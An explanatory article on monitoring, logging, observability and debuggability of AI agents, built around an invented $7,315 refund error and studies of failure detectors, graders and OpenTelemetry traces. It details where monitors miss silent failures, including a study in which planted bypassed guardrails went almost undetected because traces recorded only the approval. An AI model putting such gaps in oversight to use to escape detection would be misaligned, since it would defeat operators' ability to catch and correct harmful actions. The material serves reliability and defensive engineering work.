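# Monitoring, logging, observability and debuggability of AI agents

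## An agent run, a failed refund and four questions about it

Monitoring, logging, observability and debuggability determine what the people who run a software system can learn about its failures and what they can do about them. Engineers developed these terms for conventional software, mainly for web services in which one request passes through many programs. They now apply them to AI agents, in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a payment service. Research on the records that agents leave is recent. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, searched the literature back to 2023 and kept 90 studies, all from 2024 or later. Their survey also cites Deloitte's finding that 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature model for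 governing them.

A team can have any one of the four properties without the others, but they are easily confused because the same product often serves all of them. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 tools sold or shared as observability tools, most of which combine measurement and record-keeping with functions for testing or managing prompts. Lacking one of the properties matters a good deal with agents, because an agent can do the wrong thing while all the software around it works as designed.

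### How an agent works

A language model by itself only turns text into text. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University, points out that a model cannot open a file, run a command or check whether it was right. Another program, called the harness, has to do all that. It assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls and keeps the state of the work between calls. An agent is the model and the harness together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who evaluates an agent is therefore evaluating both.

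*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles the context, the exact input that the model receives at one call. The context contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool and its parameters, and a list of messages. In Codex, the list starts with a note on file permissions and network access, followed by any instructions from the user's configuration, then the current folder and the type of command shell, and finally what the user typed. OpenAI's server turns these parts into the final prompt and adds its own system message, so the developer of a harness may not have a complete copy of the context.

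The model then either writes a message for the user or requests a tool call. The request is only text that gives the tool's name and arguments. The harness executes the call, appends the request and the result to the message list, and sends the updated list back to the model. Codex makes each request to the model self-contained, so the model's only information about the run so far is what the harness has put into the latest context. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call. Nothing in the loop guarantees that it will, so production harnesses impose limits from outside. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum step counts, cost ceilings and time-outs among these limits.

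The context grows with each call, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the context passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the message list with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far. The new list includes an encrypted item that a reader can't decipher. Late in a long run, the model's input can therefore differ considerably from a plain list of everything that happened earlier.

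A run is one execution of an agent, from task to outcome. It consists of steps, each of which is a model call or a tool call. A boundary is any point where the run depends on something outside the harness's fixed code, such as a model call, a tool call or a reading of the clock. A trace is the linked record of one run. Within a trace, each span records one timed operation and points to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises such records. Its *Observability primer* describes the same structure for web services, where a root span covers a whole request and the spans beneath it cover the operations within that request.

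The outcome of a run is the state in which the agent leaves its environment, not the agent's last message. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Bolin similarly notes that a coding agent's main product is usually the code it has changed rather than the message announcing the change.

### The refund

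The following failure is invented. A customer asks an online shop's support agent to refund order 7315, which cost $40. The agent looks up the order, refunds $7,315 and writes a polite confirmation.

| Step | Boundary | Input | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | Instructions, tool descriptions, the customer's message | Request to look up order 7315 | Success |
| 2 | Tool call (order system) | Order number 7315 | Order record, total $40 | Success |
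| 3 | Model call | The context of step 1, plus the lookup request and the order record | Request to refund $7,315 | Success |
| 4 | Tool call (payment service) | Order 7315, amount $7,315 | Refund accepted | Success |
| 5 | Model call | The context of step 3, plus the refund request and its result | Polite confirmation to the customer | Success |

The order system returned the right record, and the payment service paid the amount in the request. Nothing crashed or timed out. This is a silent failure, a run that ends with the wrong result even though every operation reports success.

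Silent failures don't always involve an absurd number. In their survey of agent operations, Wang and colleagues construct two cases that a person might miss even while reading along. In one, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old slot until a new one is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no free slot, yet each of its calls returns a success code. In the other, an agent that handles expense claims classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. Its trace shows the normal path from receipt to payment, with every span complete, but not how the agent reached its decision. Conventional software has a milder form of the problem. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, counts a response with a success code and the wrong content as an error, and notes that only tests of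 the whole system can detect it.

### Four questions

The question for monitoring is whether anyone noticed the failure. Monitoring means measuring chosen signals to detect symptoms, which are outwardly measurable signs that something is wrong, as distinct from the cause. Suppose the shop's dashboard shows error rates and response times, and both look normal. A refund of $7,315 on a $40 order is an obvious symptom, but only to someone who compares refunds with order totals. Anthropic's sample test for a support agent includes a cruder check, a $100 cap on the refund. The cap would catch this run but would allow a $90 refund on the same order.

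Logging means recording events as they happen so that people can read them later. The question here is what the shop's system recorded. An entry with the name of the refund tool, a time and the word "success" proves that a refund took place but omits the amount. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues do not count identifiers, timestamps and status as a record of inputs and results unless the content of those inputs and results is also logged.

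Even if the log contains the amount, it may not show why the model asked for it. Whether it does is a matter of observability. The meaning of that term is disputed, but here it is the degree to which the record lets someone infer the state and reasons behind behaviour, including for questions nobody planned, such as how an order number ended up in an amount field. Answering that question has to start with the context at step 3, and even then several causes may remain possible. According to the survey of agent logs, detailed logs do not necessarily supply sufficient evidence.

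The remaining question is about debuggability, the degree to which engineers can reproduce a failure, change it at a chosen point and use it to test a repair. Resending the customer's message is a poor way to do this because an agent's output varies between runs. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has about a 42% chance of passing three trials in a row. Rare failures are even easier to miss. If the refund error occurs in one run out of 200, an unrepaired agent will still pass 20 consecutive trials about 90% of the time, and a team that had just rewritten the agent's instructions could easily conclude that the rewrite had fixed the error.

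Sources use these terms differently. Google's *Monitoring* includes text logs and tracing under monitoring. The survey page *Observability, Debugging & Robustness* puts the question of what happened at each step under observability, whereas the definitions above put it under logging. According to Google's handbook, even monitoring has no uniformly shared vocabulary. The four definitions here are therefore working definitions, used throughout.

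### How the properties come apart

The properties support one another, since nobody can replay a run without a record of it. But none of them guarantees the rest.

A shop that only counts failed calls and sends an alert when the count passes a limit has monitoring but no logging. The count is a metric, which OpenTelemetry defines as an aggregation of numeric data over a period of time. If the payment service began to reject refunds, the staff would know within minutes, but they could not tell which customers were affected because the counter keeps no record of individual events. In the $7,315 run, the count would not even rise. Good monitoring practice can widen this gap. Google recommends considering for removal any signal that no dashboard displays and no alert uses, which keeps an alerting system simple but may discard the one figure needed to answer an unforeseen question.

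Stored events can lack the context that explains them, and under a widely used standard this is the default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in the version of April 2026, require the span for a model call to include the name of the operation and the provider. They recommend including token counts and the reason the model stopped, among other items. The input messages, system instructions, tool descriptions and model output are all opt-in. This is reasonable, since messages are likely to contain personal data, and tool descriptions can be so large that the conventions advise against recording them by default. A shop that followed the defaults would have three spans for the model calls in the refund run, and payment records showing that $7,315 went out. It would have logging but weak observability, because it could not find out what text the model had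 received before requesting that sum.

If the shop has a complete record of every context, reply and tool result, but the provider retires the model a month later, the run is still observable but only partly debuggable. Investigators can read the context at step 3 and look for whatever might have led to the wrong amount. They can also replay the run by running the harness again with recorded results in place of live ones. A replay can test some repairs, such as a rule in the harness that blocks any refund above the order total. That test needs only the recorded request, and the replay will show whether the rule stops it. A replay can't test a reworded tool description, because the new wording changes the context and the retired model is no longer available to reply to it. Trying the new wording on a newer model wouldn't show whether it fixed the problem, since that model might refund $40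 under the old wording too.

Finally, a shop might save the model version and every recorded result, so that its engineers could rerun any past run and change any step, but still have nobody watching the refunds. The $7,315 would then be discovered only when an accountant closed the month or an honest customer wrote in. Being able to debug the run would not recover the money. An experiment by Wang and colleagues on agent operations gives some idea of the effect of late detection. They ran an agent on 32 small tasks, three times each, and planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs. Some of the agent's actions, such as changing the wrong order, had permanent effects. When repair began only after a final check had reported failure, the end state was correct in 99% of runs, but only half of the runs had avoided an unsafe action. Detection during the run raised that share to 87.5%. The detector found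 all 72 planted faults and raised no false alarms, but this was partly because the benchmark was controlled, and a shop with real customers should not count on the same result.

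## Monitoring: detecting that something is wrong

Monitoring turns a stream of events into a decision about whether to interrupt someone. A team chooses a signal, such as the amount of each refund, and aggregates it over a run or a period of time. It then raises an alert if the result crosses a threshold or departs too far from a baseline. A poor choice at any of these steps can hide a failure. If the shop makes 10,000 refunds a day averaging $40, one refund of $7,315 raises the average by 73 cents, but a chart of each day's largest refund would show it immediately. Google warns that average response times can hide problems in the same way. A web service can average 100 milliseconds while 1% of its requests take five seconds.

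A threshold is a fixed limit, such as a $100 cap on refunds. A baseline describes normal behaviour and is usually learned from past runs. Google generally avoids monitoring systems that learn their own thresholds, because simple rules are easier to understand and trust. An agent's normal behaviour is harder to capture in a rule because the agent may take a different path each time, so some researchers learn it from examples.

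Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, does this with healthy runs alone. The monitor predicts measurable features of an agent's next step, such as the content of its output and the type of action, and treats the size of the prediction error as surprise. Since a run may go wrong gradually, the monitor adds up surprise from step to step:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − κ)

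Here z(t) is the surprise at step t in standardised units, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The score S stays near zero in a normal run and climbs when small surprises persist. Dubey sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of healthy runs, such as 5%, ever reaches it.

This method needs time to accumulate evidence. In an outside collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the point where they went wrong, and the monitor caught none of these. The refund agent's failure is just as short, because it pays out one step after requesting the wrong amount. A baseline is also specific to one configuration. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and applied it to another on the same tasks, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and ranked failed runs above healthy ones only about half the time. Recalibrating it on the new model's own healthy runs restored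 good performance, so a shop that changes its model should expect to rebuild its baseline.

### Symptoms and causes

According to Google's handbook, a monitoring system should show what is broken (the symptom) and why (the cause). For example, slow responses are a symptom, and an overloaded processor may be the cause. Google advises engineers to spend much more effort catching symptoms than causes. A symptom shows that users are already affected, while many potential causes never harm anyone.

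Whether something is a symptom or a cause depends on who is looking. In Google's example, slow database reads are a symptom to the database team and a cause to the team whose website depends on the database. Similarly, the shop's accountant would see the $7,315 payment as the symptom and the agent's request for that sum as its cause. To the agent's developers, the request is a symptom, and they still have to explain why the model made it.

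Google recommends monitoring four signals for any service that has users: latency (response time), traffic, errors and saturation (how close the system is to its capacity). Measured in the usual way, none of them would reveal the refund. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether a system provides consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it continues to work as intended. Operational monitoring covers latency and explicit errors, while silent failures fall under functionality monitoring.

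Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found no trusted standards for monitoring deployed AI. One participant said "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." According to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, monitoring may not capture task success, the accuracy of tool selection or cost per task by default, so developers have to add these measurements themselves.

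### Signals that fit agents

Repeated actions are among the easiest signals to collect. The harness reduces each tool call to a signature, such as the tool's name and arguments, and counts how often the same one recurs. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent searched twice for the indentation of a poem and then opened the same pages repeatedly. Every call succeeded, but the run used 11,749 tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) and ended in a loop. Repetition can also be harmless. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one trace with 1,591 identical entries that came from the software framework checking a queue for events. Counting exact repeats may also miss an agent that rewords each fruitless search.

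A monitor can instead look for steps that add no new information. Li and colleagues count new web addresses and newly extracted facts, and treat a series of steps with few of either as stagnation. This would catch the reworded searches if they kept returning the same pages. But new material may be irrelevant. In another of their runs, an agent looking for a restaurant opened a shop's product page and gave a final answer that barely resembled the evidence it had collected. There were no tool errors, and the system accepted the answer.

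The tool-error rate, the share of tool calls that fail, is good for detecting a broken service. It predicts the outcome of a run less well, because agents can recover from errors. One run in the same study had three consecutive errors in its execution tool, yet about two thirds of the sentences in its answer closely matched the recorded evidence.

Tracking tokens, spending or tool calls reveals runs that are out of control, but difficult tasks also use more of each. Li and colleagues' system used about 8,200 tokens on the easiest group of tasks and 16,400 on the hardest, so a single limit would mostly flag hard tasks. It would also miss errors that don't increase usage, such as a wrong refund, which takes no more tokens or tool calls than a correct one.

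Krishna Chaitanya Balusu's AgentTelemetry, an open-source toolkit and benchmark, turns several of these signals into rules that detect circular delegation between agents, endless retries, runaway spending and contexts that exceed the model's limit. According to its project page, it detected all eight types of fault in its own experiments. A rule can check some of these directly, such as exceeding a token budget, so success on them is unsurprising. The result also doesn't show how often the rules fire on healthy runs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the benchmark compares formats for recording runs rather than methods of detecting failures in them.

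Graders are the only signal in this group that assesses whether the work is right. A grader is a program or a second model that scores an agent's output. Teams often use graders in testing but can also run them on live traffic. Dubey tested a grader that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on 161 prompts. It caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases, whereas Dubey's analysis had assumed 90% and 2%. It caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted material had entered the context. A newer model might do better, but these results are a reason to measure a grader's accuracy before relying on it.

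A fixed check can do better than a model where the task allows it. Dubey's checks use the tool results an agent received to recalculate the total it reports, and confirm that it made every call the task required. On 120 runs collected after the checks were final, they caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. This worked because the tasks specified which calls were necessary and how to calculate the total from the results. Few requests to a support agent are this predictable, although refunds come close because the order total limits the amount.

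Dubey also checks that every sum of money in an agent's answer can be traced to a tool result. A loose version of this check could pass the refund, because the number 7315 appears in the order record as the order number. If the order system had returned a plausible but wrong total of $45, no check on the run's own data would have caught the error. Dubey concludes that detecting this kind of error requires an outside reference, such as the customer's card statement.

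### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose an agent fails in 1% of 10,000 runs, and a detector catches 90% of failures but also wrongly flags 5% of good runs. It catches 90 of the 100 failures and flags 495 of the 9,900 good runs. Only about 15% of the team's 585 alerts are real failures, and ten failures raise no alert.

In general, if p is the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the detector catches and f the share of good runs that it flags, then

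share of alerts that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The rarer the failure, the worse the result.

| Share of runs that fail | Failures in 10,000 runs | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes because most runs are good in every row. Catching more failures doesn't help much, since at a failure rate of 1%, even a detector that caught every failure would be right in only 17% of its alerts. For at least half the alerts to be real at that failure rate, the original detector would have to flag no more than 0.9% of good runs. If one run in 1,000 failed, the limit would be 0.09%.

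Research results can obscure this problem because failures are much more common in benchmarks than in most working services. If half of all runs failed, the same detector would be right 95% of the time. Small tests also can't show that a false-alarm rate is low enough. A check that wrongly flagged 4.5% of healthy runs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none in a test of 64. Another of Dubey's checks tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return. It raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs, which is much stronger evidence of a low rate. But it found only two of the kinds of failure that Dubey planted, and fewer than half the cases of each.

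Besides taking time to read, false alarms can lead people to miss real alerts. Google reports that employees begin to skim or ignore alerts when they are too frequent. The team behind Bigtable, Google's database service, received so many that it often overlooked the problems affecting users. The team turned off its email alerts and temporarily relaxed its performance target, which gave it time to fix the underlying faults.

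One remedy is to have a second detector confirm each alert. If the 585 flagged runs went to a grader with the accuracy that Dubey measured, and the two detectors' errors were independent, about 75 alerts would remain, of which 49 would be real. The share of real alerts would rise from 15% to 66%, but half of all failures would go unreported. The errors are also probably not independent. In Dubey's data, the statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted context, a type of failure that the grader usually missed, so requiring both to agree would discard most of those correct alerts.

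A team can also track the number of flags instead of investigating each one. If the failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the detector would flag about 670 runs in 10,000 instead of 585. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 23, so the team could be fairly confident that something had changed. But it would not know which runs had failed, and the warning would come too late to stop any particular refund.

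### Early warnings and wasted computation

Li and colleagues tested how early the signals that are easy to collect appear in runs that fail. In their system, an orchestrator decides what to do next, a search agent finds sources and an execution agent carries out computations. They ran it on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with a limit of eight orchestrator steps and eight tool calls per run. In 98 runs, the system produced an answer that the orchestrator marked as usable, and in the other 67 it did not.

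The system issued at least one warning in 56 of the 67 failed runs (84%). On average, those 56 runs spent 58% of their tokens after the first warning, which is the most an intervention could have saved. The system also warned in 27 of the 98 usable runs, and stopping every warned run would have lost those too. Two thirds of the 83 warned runs failed, but that share was so high partly because 41% of all runs in the experiment failed. In a service where 1% of runs failed, the same warning rates would make only about 3% of warnings correct. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using warnings to redirect an agent or trigger a closer check, rather than to stop runs automatically.

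A grader compared 30 of the usable answers with the reference answers and judged only 12 correct. Some of the 27 apparent false alarms may therefore have been warnings about wrong answers, while other wrong answers probably passed without a warning. The study mainly shows that signals that take little compute can predict when a run will end without an answer, and it provides much less evidence about silent failures.

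Li and colleagues also tried acting on the warnings in ten medium-difficulty tasks. The system varied its searches after a loop warning and had to open a source after a warning about missing evidence. Eight of the ten runs produced usable answers, compared with 62% of runs at that level in the main experiment. An unchanged system would do at least as well by chance about one time in five. The share of tokens used after a warning fell from 64% to 30%, but the lower figure comes from a single failed run.

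Early warning may also depend heavily on the kind of task. In *CatchBench*, Zhao and colleagues tested detectors on the first quarter, half and three quarters of a run, and on the complete run. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a failed run above a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. On 376 coding runs, a detector that used the structure of the run scored 0.74 after the first quarter. However, failed runs in this collection tended to be shorter, and adding structural information to a flexible model of run size did not measurably improve its predictions. On 660 runs from tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks much like the refund, no detector reached 0.70 even with the complete run.

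### Detecting a fault and locating it

An alert is more useful if it also indicates what kind of fault occurred and where. Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could identify faults from traces. They planted ten kinds of fault in five applications, including a database assistant and a book-writing system. The faults included failed or slow tools, corrupted results, requests sent to the wrong agent and bypassed guardrails (checks that should block forbidden requests). Each application ran on five inputs, once with each fault and once without any, which produced 250 faulty traces and 25 clean ones. The researchers then removed all signs of the planting and asked five language models to rank the possible faults in each trace, with "no fault" as an option.

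The models differed greatly in how well they recognised a healthy run. The smallest judged only one of the 25 clean traces to be fault-free, while DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest of the five overall, judged 22 correctly. DeepSeek also did well when the trace contained an explicit error, placing a failed tool among its top three answers in 24 of 25 cases and a timeout between agents in 23. It did the same for a bypassed guardrail in only one of 25 cases, and the models usually answered that there was no fault. The trace recorded that the guardrail had approved the request, and nothing in it showed that the approval was wrong.

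DeepSeek included an endless loop among its top three answers in only two of 25 cases, even though the summary of each trace listed how often a call had been repeated. Zhang and colleagues had verified that every loop contained at least three identical calls, so a simple counter should have found them all. They left comparing the models with such rules to future work. A model got credit only if it named the fault correctly, so these scores understate how often it noticed that something was wrong.

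Locating faults was harder than recognising clean runs. DeepSeek's first answer named the right type of fault in 24.8% of faulty traces, against about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31% of the 225 traces where the fault had a definite location, and got both right in 22%. A team using DeepSeek would get few false alerts by the study's standards, but most of its diagnoses would point engineers to the wrong component.

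Some diagnoses improved when a model could compare the faulty run with a clean run on the same input. For one of the mid-sized models, top-three accuracy (the share of cases with the right answer among its top three) rose by 55 percentage points for oversized context and by 35 for slow tools. The comparison did not help with bypassed guardrails, because the clean run also showed an approval. A live service would rarely have a clean run of the same customer request to compare against.

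In the same study, half of the full traces exceeded about 108,000 tokens. DeepSeek's analysis cost roughly six cents per full trace, but less than one cent when each span was shortened to a single line, with similar accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test, DeepSeek changed its first answer in 48% of traces, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. All the planted faults came from the agents' surroundings, so the experiment does not measure how well these models would detect an agent's own mistake.

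### What an alert leaves unexplained

An alert on refunds above the order total would give the shop the order, the amount and the time, but not the reason. The model may have confused two fields, the tool description may have been ambiguous, or the customer's message may have contained a misleading instruction. *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, argues that conventional records can identify a failed request but often not the event that caused it. A participant in the NIST workshops raised a more basic difficulty, that teams may have no plan for responding to the anomalies they detect.

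Operators can sometimes repair a failed run without knowing what caused the failure. Dubey returned 55 failed runs to their last fact-gathering step and reran them from there. Rerunning alone corrected 16%. Telling the agent which check it had failed, without supplying the right figure, raised this to 45%. The method suits errors the agent can correct before anyone receives the result, such as a wrong total in a report. It can't reverse a payment that has already been made, and it leaves the underlying fault in place for the next customer.

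## Logging: recording what happened

To find the fault behind the $7,315 refund, an engineer has to rely on what the shop's system logged at the time. The log is useful only if the relevant events reached storage with enough detail to tell them apart and connect them to the rest of the run.

### From an event to a stored record

When the harness calls the payment service, extra code around the call creates a record of it. Engineers call this code instrumentation. It could write a line of free text such as "refund 7315 ok", but a reader couldn't tell whether 7315 was the order number or the amount. A structured record avoids this by giving each value its own named field:

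```
time         2026-10-05T14:03:07.412Z
trace_id     a41f...
span_id      04
parent_id    00
operation    execute_tool
tool         issue_refund
order_id     7315
amount_usd   7315.00
status       success
```

A program can search these fields for every refund above $1,000 or compare each amount with the order total. The identifiers near the top connect the record to others from the same run.

The record normally waits in a memory buffer before it reaches storage. Every few seconds, a background process sends the buffer's contents to a collector, a program that receives and filters records and forwards them to a database. By default, Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, sends traces and log events every five seconds and metrics every 60 seconds, according to its documentation.

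With buffering, the agent doesn't have to wait for records to be stored. A post from CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, recommends that tool calls never wait for a tracing service. If that service becomes unreachable, the team loses records but the agent keeps working. This is sensible for most events, but records are most likely to be lost when other things are also failing.

### From a flat list to a tree

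A busy agent may serve hundreds of customers at once, so entries from different runs mix in the log. Spans solve this with the identifiers in the record above. A viewing program collects all spans with the same trace identifier, finds the one without a parent, and attaches each of the others to the span that its parent pointer names. With invented times, the refund run looks like this:

```
invoke_agent  support agent                        0.0-6.4 s
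├── chat          step 1: request order lookup     0.0-1.8 s
├── execute_tool  step 2: look up order 7315       1.8-2.0 s
├── chat          step 3: request $7,315 refund    2.0-4.1 s
├── execute_tool  step 4: issue refund             4.1-4.9 s
│   └── web request to the payment service         4.2-4.8 s
└── chat          step 5: write confirmation       4.9-6.4 s
```

A parent pointer captures only a narrow kind of cause, so *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is too generous in describing such a trace as a causal account of an agent's behaviour as well as a chronological record. In the tree, the refund call is a sibling of the model call that requested it, because the model call had ended before the harness ran the tool. Anthropic's Agent SDK uses the same arrangement, as does Cloudflare, which runs a cloud platform for web applications and agents. A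 separate identifier for the tool call can link the request to its execution if both spans record it. The tree's structure does not explain how the order number became an amount.

The same method can join the records of several agents. Suppose the support agent passes refunds to a payments agent that another team runs. With each request, the support agent can send the trace identifier and the calling span's identifier in a standard text format called W3C trace context. The payments agent puts the same trace identifier on its own spans and records the calling span as their parent, so both teams' records form one tree. If the payments agent ignores these identifiers, it starts an unrelated trace, and someone has to match the two traces by time and order number.

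Anthropic's Agent SDK passes this value from a developer's application to the agent, and can pass it to each shell command the agent runs. When one agent starts another, the second agent's spans appear beneath the tool call that started it. However, interactive sessions of the underlying program ignore an incoming value, so the trace can break there without an error.

One trace may also cover less than a whole conversation. Cloudflare creates a trace for each turn (one request and the agent's response) and links the turns with a conversation identifier. If the customer gave the order number in one message and asked for the refund in the next, an engineer would need both traces. Even a complete set of traces may not identify the customer. Anthropic warns that the identity fields in its SDK's events describe the credential the service uses, so developers who serve many people from one deployment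 must add each user's identity themselves.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Tools from different companies can read the same trace only if they use the same names for what it contains. The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI supply names for operations and their attributes, which are the named fields attached to a span. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents, and a companion document covers model calls. The operations most relevant to agents are listed below.

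| Operation | What the span covers | Attributes useful for investigating a failure |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One call to an agent | Agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier |
| `chat` | One model call | Model requested and model that replied; token counts; reason for stopping |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool name; arguments and result, if the developer records them |
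| `retrieval` | A search of stored documents | Source of the data |
| `create_agent` | The creation of an agent, usually on a remote service | Agent name, version and model |

OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate fields for the model a program requests and the model that replies. In one example, a program requests "gpt-4" and receives a reply from "gpt-4-0613", a specific version. If wrong refunds began on the day a provider moved the general name to a new version, an engineer could see the connection only in the second field. The conventions require an error type only when an operation ends in an error, so none of the spans in the refund run would have one.

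The conventions are still labelled "Development", so names and structure can change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider and reorganised the chat history. An earlier design had recorded each message as a separate event, so long conversations produced many records that were hard to search. Later releases added definitions for retrieval, reasoning tokens and workflows. According to TrueFoundry, another vendor, version 1.42.0 moved the conventions to their own repository.

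These changes can cause searches to miss events. OpenTelemetry's guidance is that existing instrumentation that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep the old names by default. Two programs in the same organization may therefore use different names for the same field. A search for the new name would then return only one program's model calls, with no warning that the others are missing.

### Whether the log includes the content

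The OpenTelemetry conventions leave content out by default, but products that follow them can set their own defaults, which vary even between products from the same company.

Cloudflare documents two frameworks, Think and Flue, that record agents automatically and produce the same standard spans. Think stores no messages, tool arguments or tool results by default. Flue stores all of these, along with system instructions and tool definitions. If the shop had built its agent on Think and kept the default settings, the trace would show a successful refund call lasting 0.8 seconds. With Flue, it would also show the amount, the order record and the wording of the refund tool's description. Whether anyone could investigate the error would therefore depend on the framework, which the developers may have chosen for unrelated reasons.

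A trace that records content can still be incomplete. Cloudflare may cut off long messages and tool results, and describes its traces as "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation." It keeps them for three days on its free plan and seven on its paid plan. An accountant who found the refund at the end of the month would probably be too late to see its trace, unless the shop had exported a copy.

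On 14 October 2026, Anthropic added trace export to the Claude Platform, its service for developers, as a public beta (*Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform*, 2026). The beta covers direct requests to Anthropic's models, agents that Anthropic hosts, and programs built with its software libraries. Customers can send traces to any compatible tool, and the traces include the latency, token counts and identifiers of each step.

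Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026) reports that exports from Anthropic's servers default to "Metadata only", with full content as an option. It also describes two sources of spans. Anthropic's servers can record requests from any program, as well as tools that run on those servers, such as web search. Only the software library can record tools that run on the customer's own machines. The shop's refund tool would run on the shop's machines, so server-side tracing alone would produce spans for the model calls but not for the payment. With both kinds of tracing on, the spans join into one trace.

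Anthropic has made different choices for other products. Its Agent SDK exports nothing until a developer turns telemetry on, and even then it leaves out the content the agent reads and writes. But once an organisation connects its own collector to the Claude add-ins for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook, Anthropic sends every attribute of every span. An organisation that uses both products could easily assume they record the same things.

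### Missing, misplaced and altered events

Many services keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If the shop kept a random 1%, it would have a 1% chance of keeping the $7,315 run. Even if ten runs failed that day, it would have about a 90% chance of keeping none of them.

A sampler that decides at the start of a run has to do so before the outcome is known. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the attributes that should be available at that point for sampling decisions include the operation, the provider and the requested model, all of which would be the same for a correct refund. A sampler can instead wait until the run has finished and keep every trace with an error or a long delay. This catches crashes but would miss the refund run, which had no error and took 6.4 seconds. A better rule would keep every run that called the refund tool, whatever its status.

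Selective sampling also distorts totals. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs end in an error, and the shop keeps all of these plus 1% of the others. It will store 100 failed runs and 99 successful ones, so about half of its traces will contain errors even though only 1% of runs failed. To estimate the real rate, an analyst needs to know how likely the sampler was to keep each trace.

Events can also appear in the wrong order. Each program empties its buffer on its own schedule, so records may arrive long after the events they describe. Sorting them by timestamp helps only if the programs' clocks agree. If the payment service's clock ran two seconds slow, its record would place the payment between 2.2 and 2.8 seconds into the run, before the model had finished requesting it. The parent pointer would still be correct because it doesn't depend on a clock. Some systems also assemble the trace later. OpenAI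 builds traces for its hosted agents after a turn ends, and token counts may arrive even later, so an engineer who looks immediately may see an incomplete trace.

A crash destroys any records still in the buffer. Suppose the harness last exported its records 3.9 seconds into the refund run, the payment went through at 4.8 seconds, and the operating system killed the harness at 5.0 seconds. The log would end with the order lookup. An engineer might conclude that no refund had occurred, restart the run, and pay the customer twice.

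*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) calls the interval between an outside action and a lasting record of its result a commitment gap. It recommends recording the intended action, with a unique identifier, before acting. After a crash, a replacement program finds the intended action with no recorded result and tries again with the same identifier. The payment service can then recognise the repeated request and return the earlier result. This works only if the intention reaches permanent storage before the payment starts, so it can't go through a buffer that empties every five seconds. The shop would have to accept a short delay for refunds, but less important events could still use the buffer.

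A broken logging connection can be harder to notice than a crash. By default, the program underneath Anthropic's Agent SDK discards records it can't export and reports no error to the application. The agent continues normally, and its dashboard may look the same as when nobody is using the service. Operators could tell an idle agent from a broken connection by regularly sending a test record through the same path.

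Instrumentation can also change the run it records. In making the case for their auditing engine, which attaches to an agent's existing framework, Wang and colleagues note that adapters and proxies placed between an agent and its model may alter the model's settings or the route of its calls. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers must not send telemetry to the agent program's standard output, because the Agent SDK uses it to communicate with the program. Recording can also slow a run enough to change which of two parallel calls finishes first. A team can check for such effects by running the same tasks with and without instrumentation, although it will need many runs to separate the effects from the agent's ordinary variation.

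### Recording gaps and exposing changes

A log may contain no record of a refund because the agent never issued one, the sampler dropped the run, a crash emptied the buffer, or the retention period ended. An investigator can tell these cases apart only if the system records that data was dropped, lost or deleted.

OpenAI follows this rule for token counts, where a blank value means the count is unknown, not zero. If eight runs used 10,000 tokens each and the counts for two more are missing, treating the missing counts as zero would give an average of 8,000. The correct conclusion is that the eight known runs averaged 10,000 and the other two counts are unknown.

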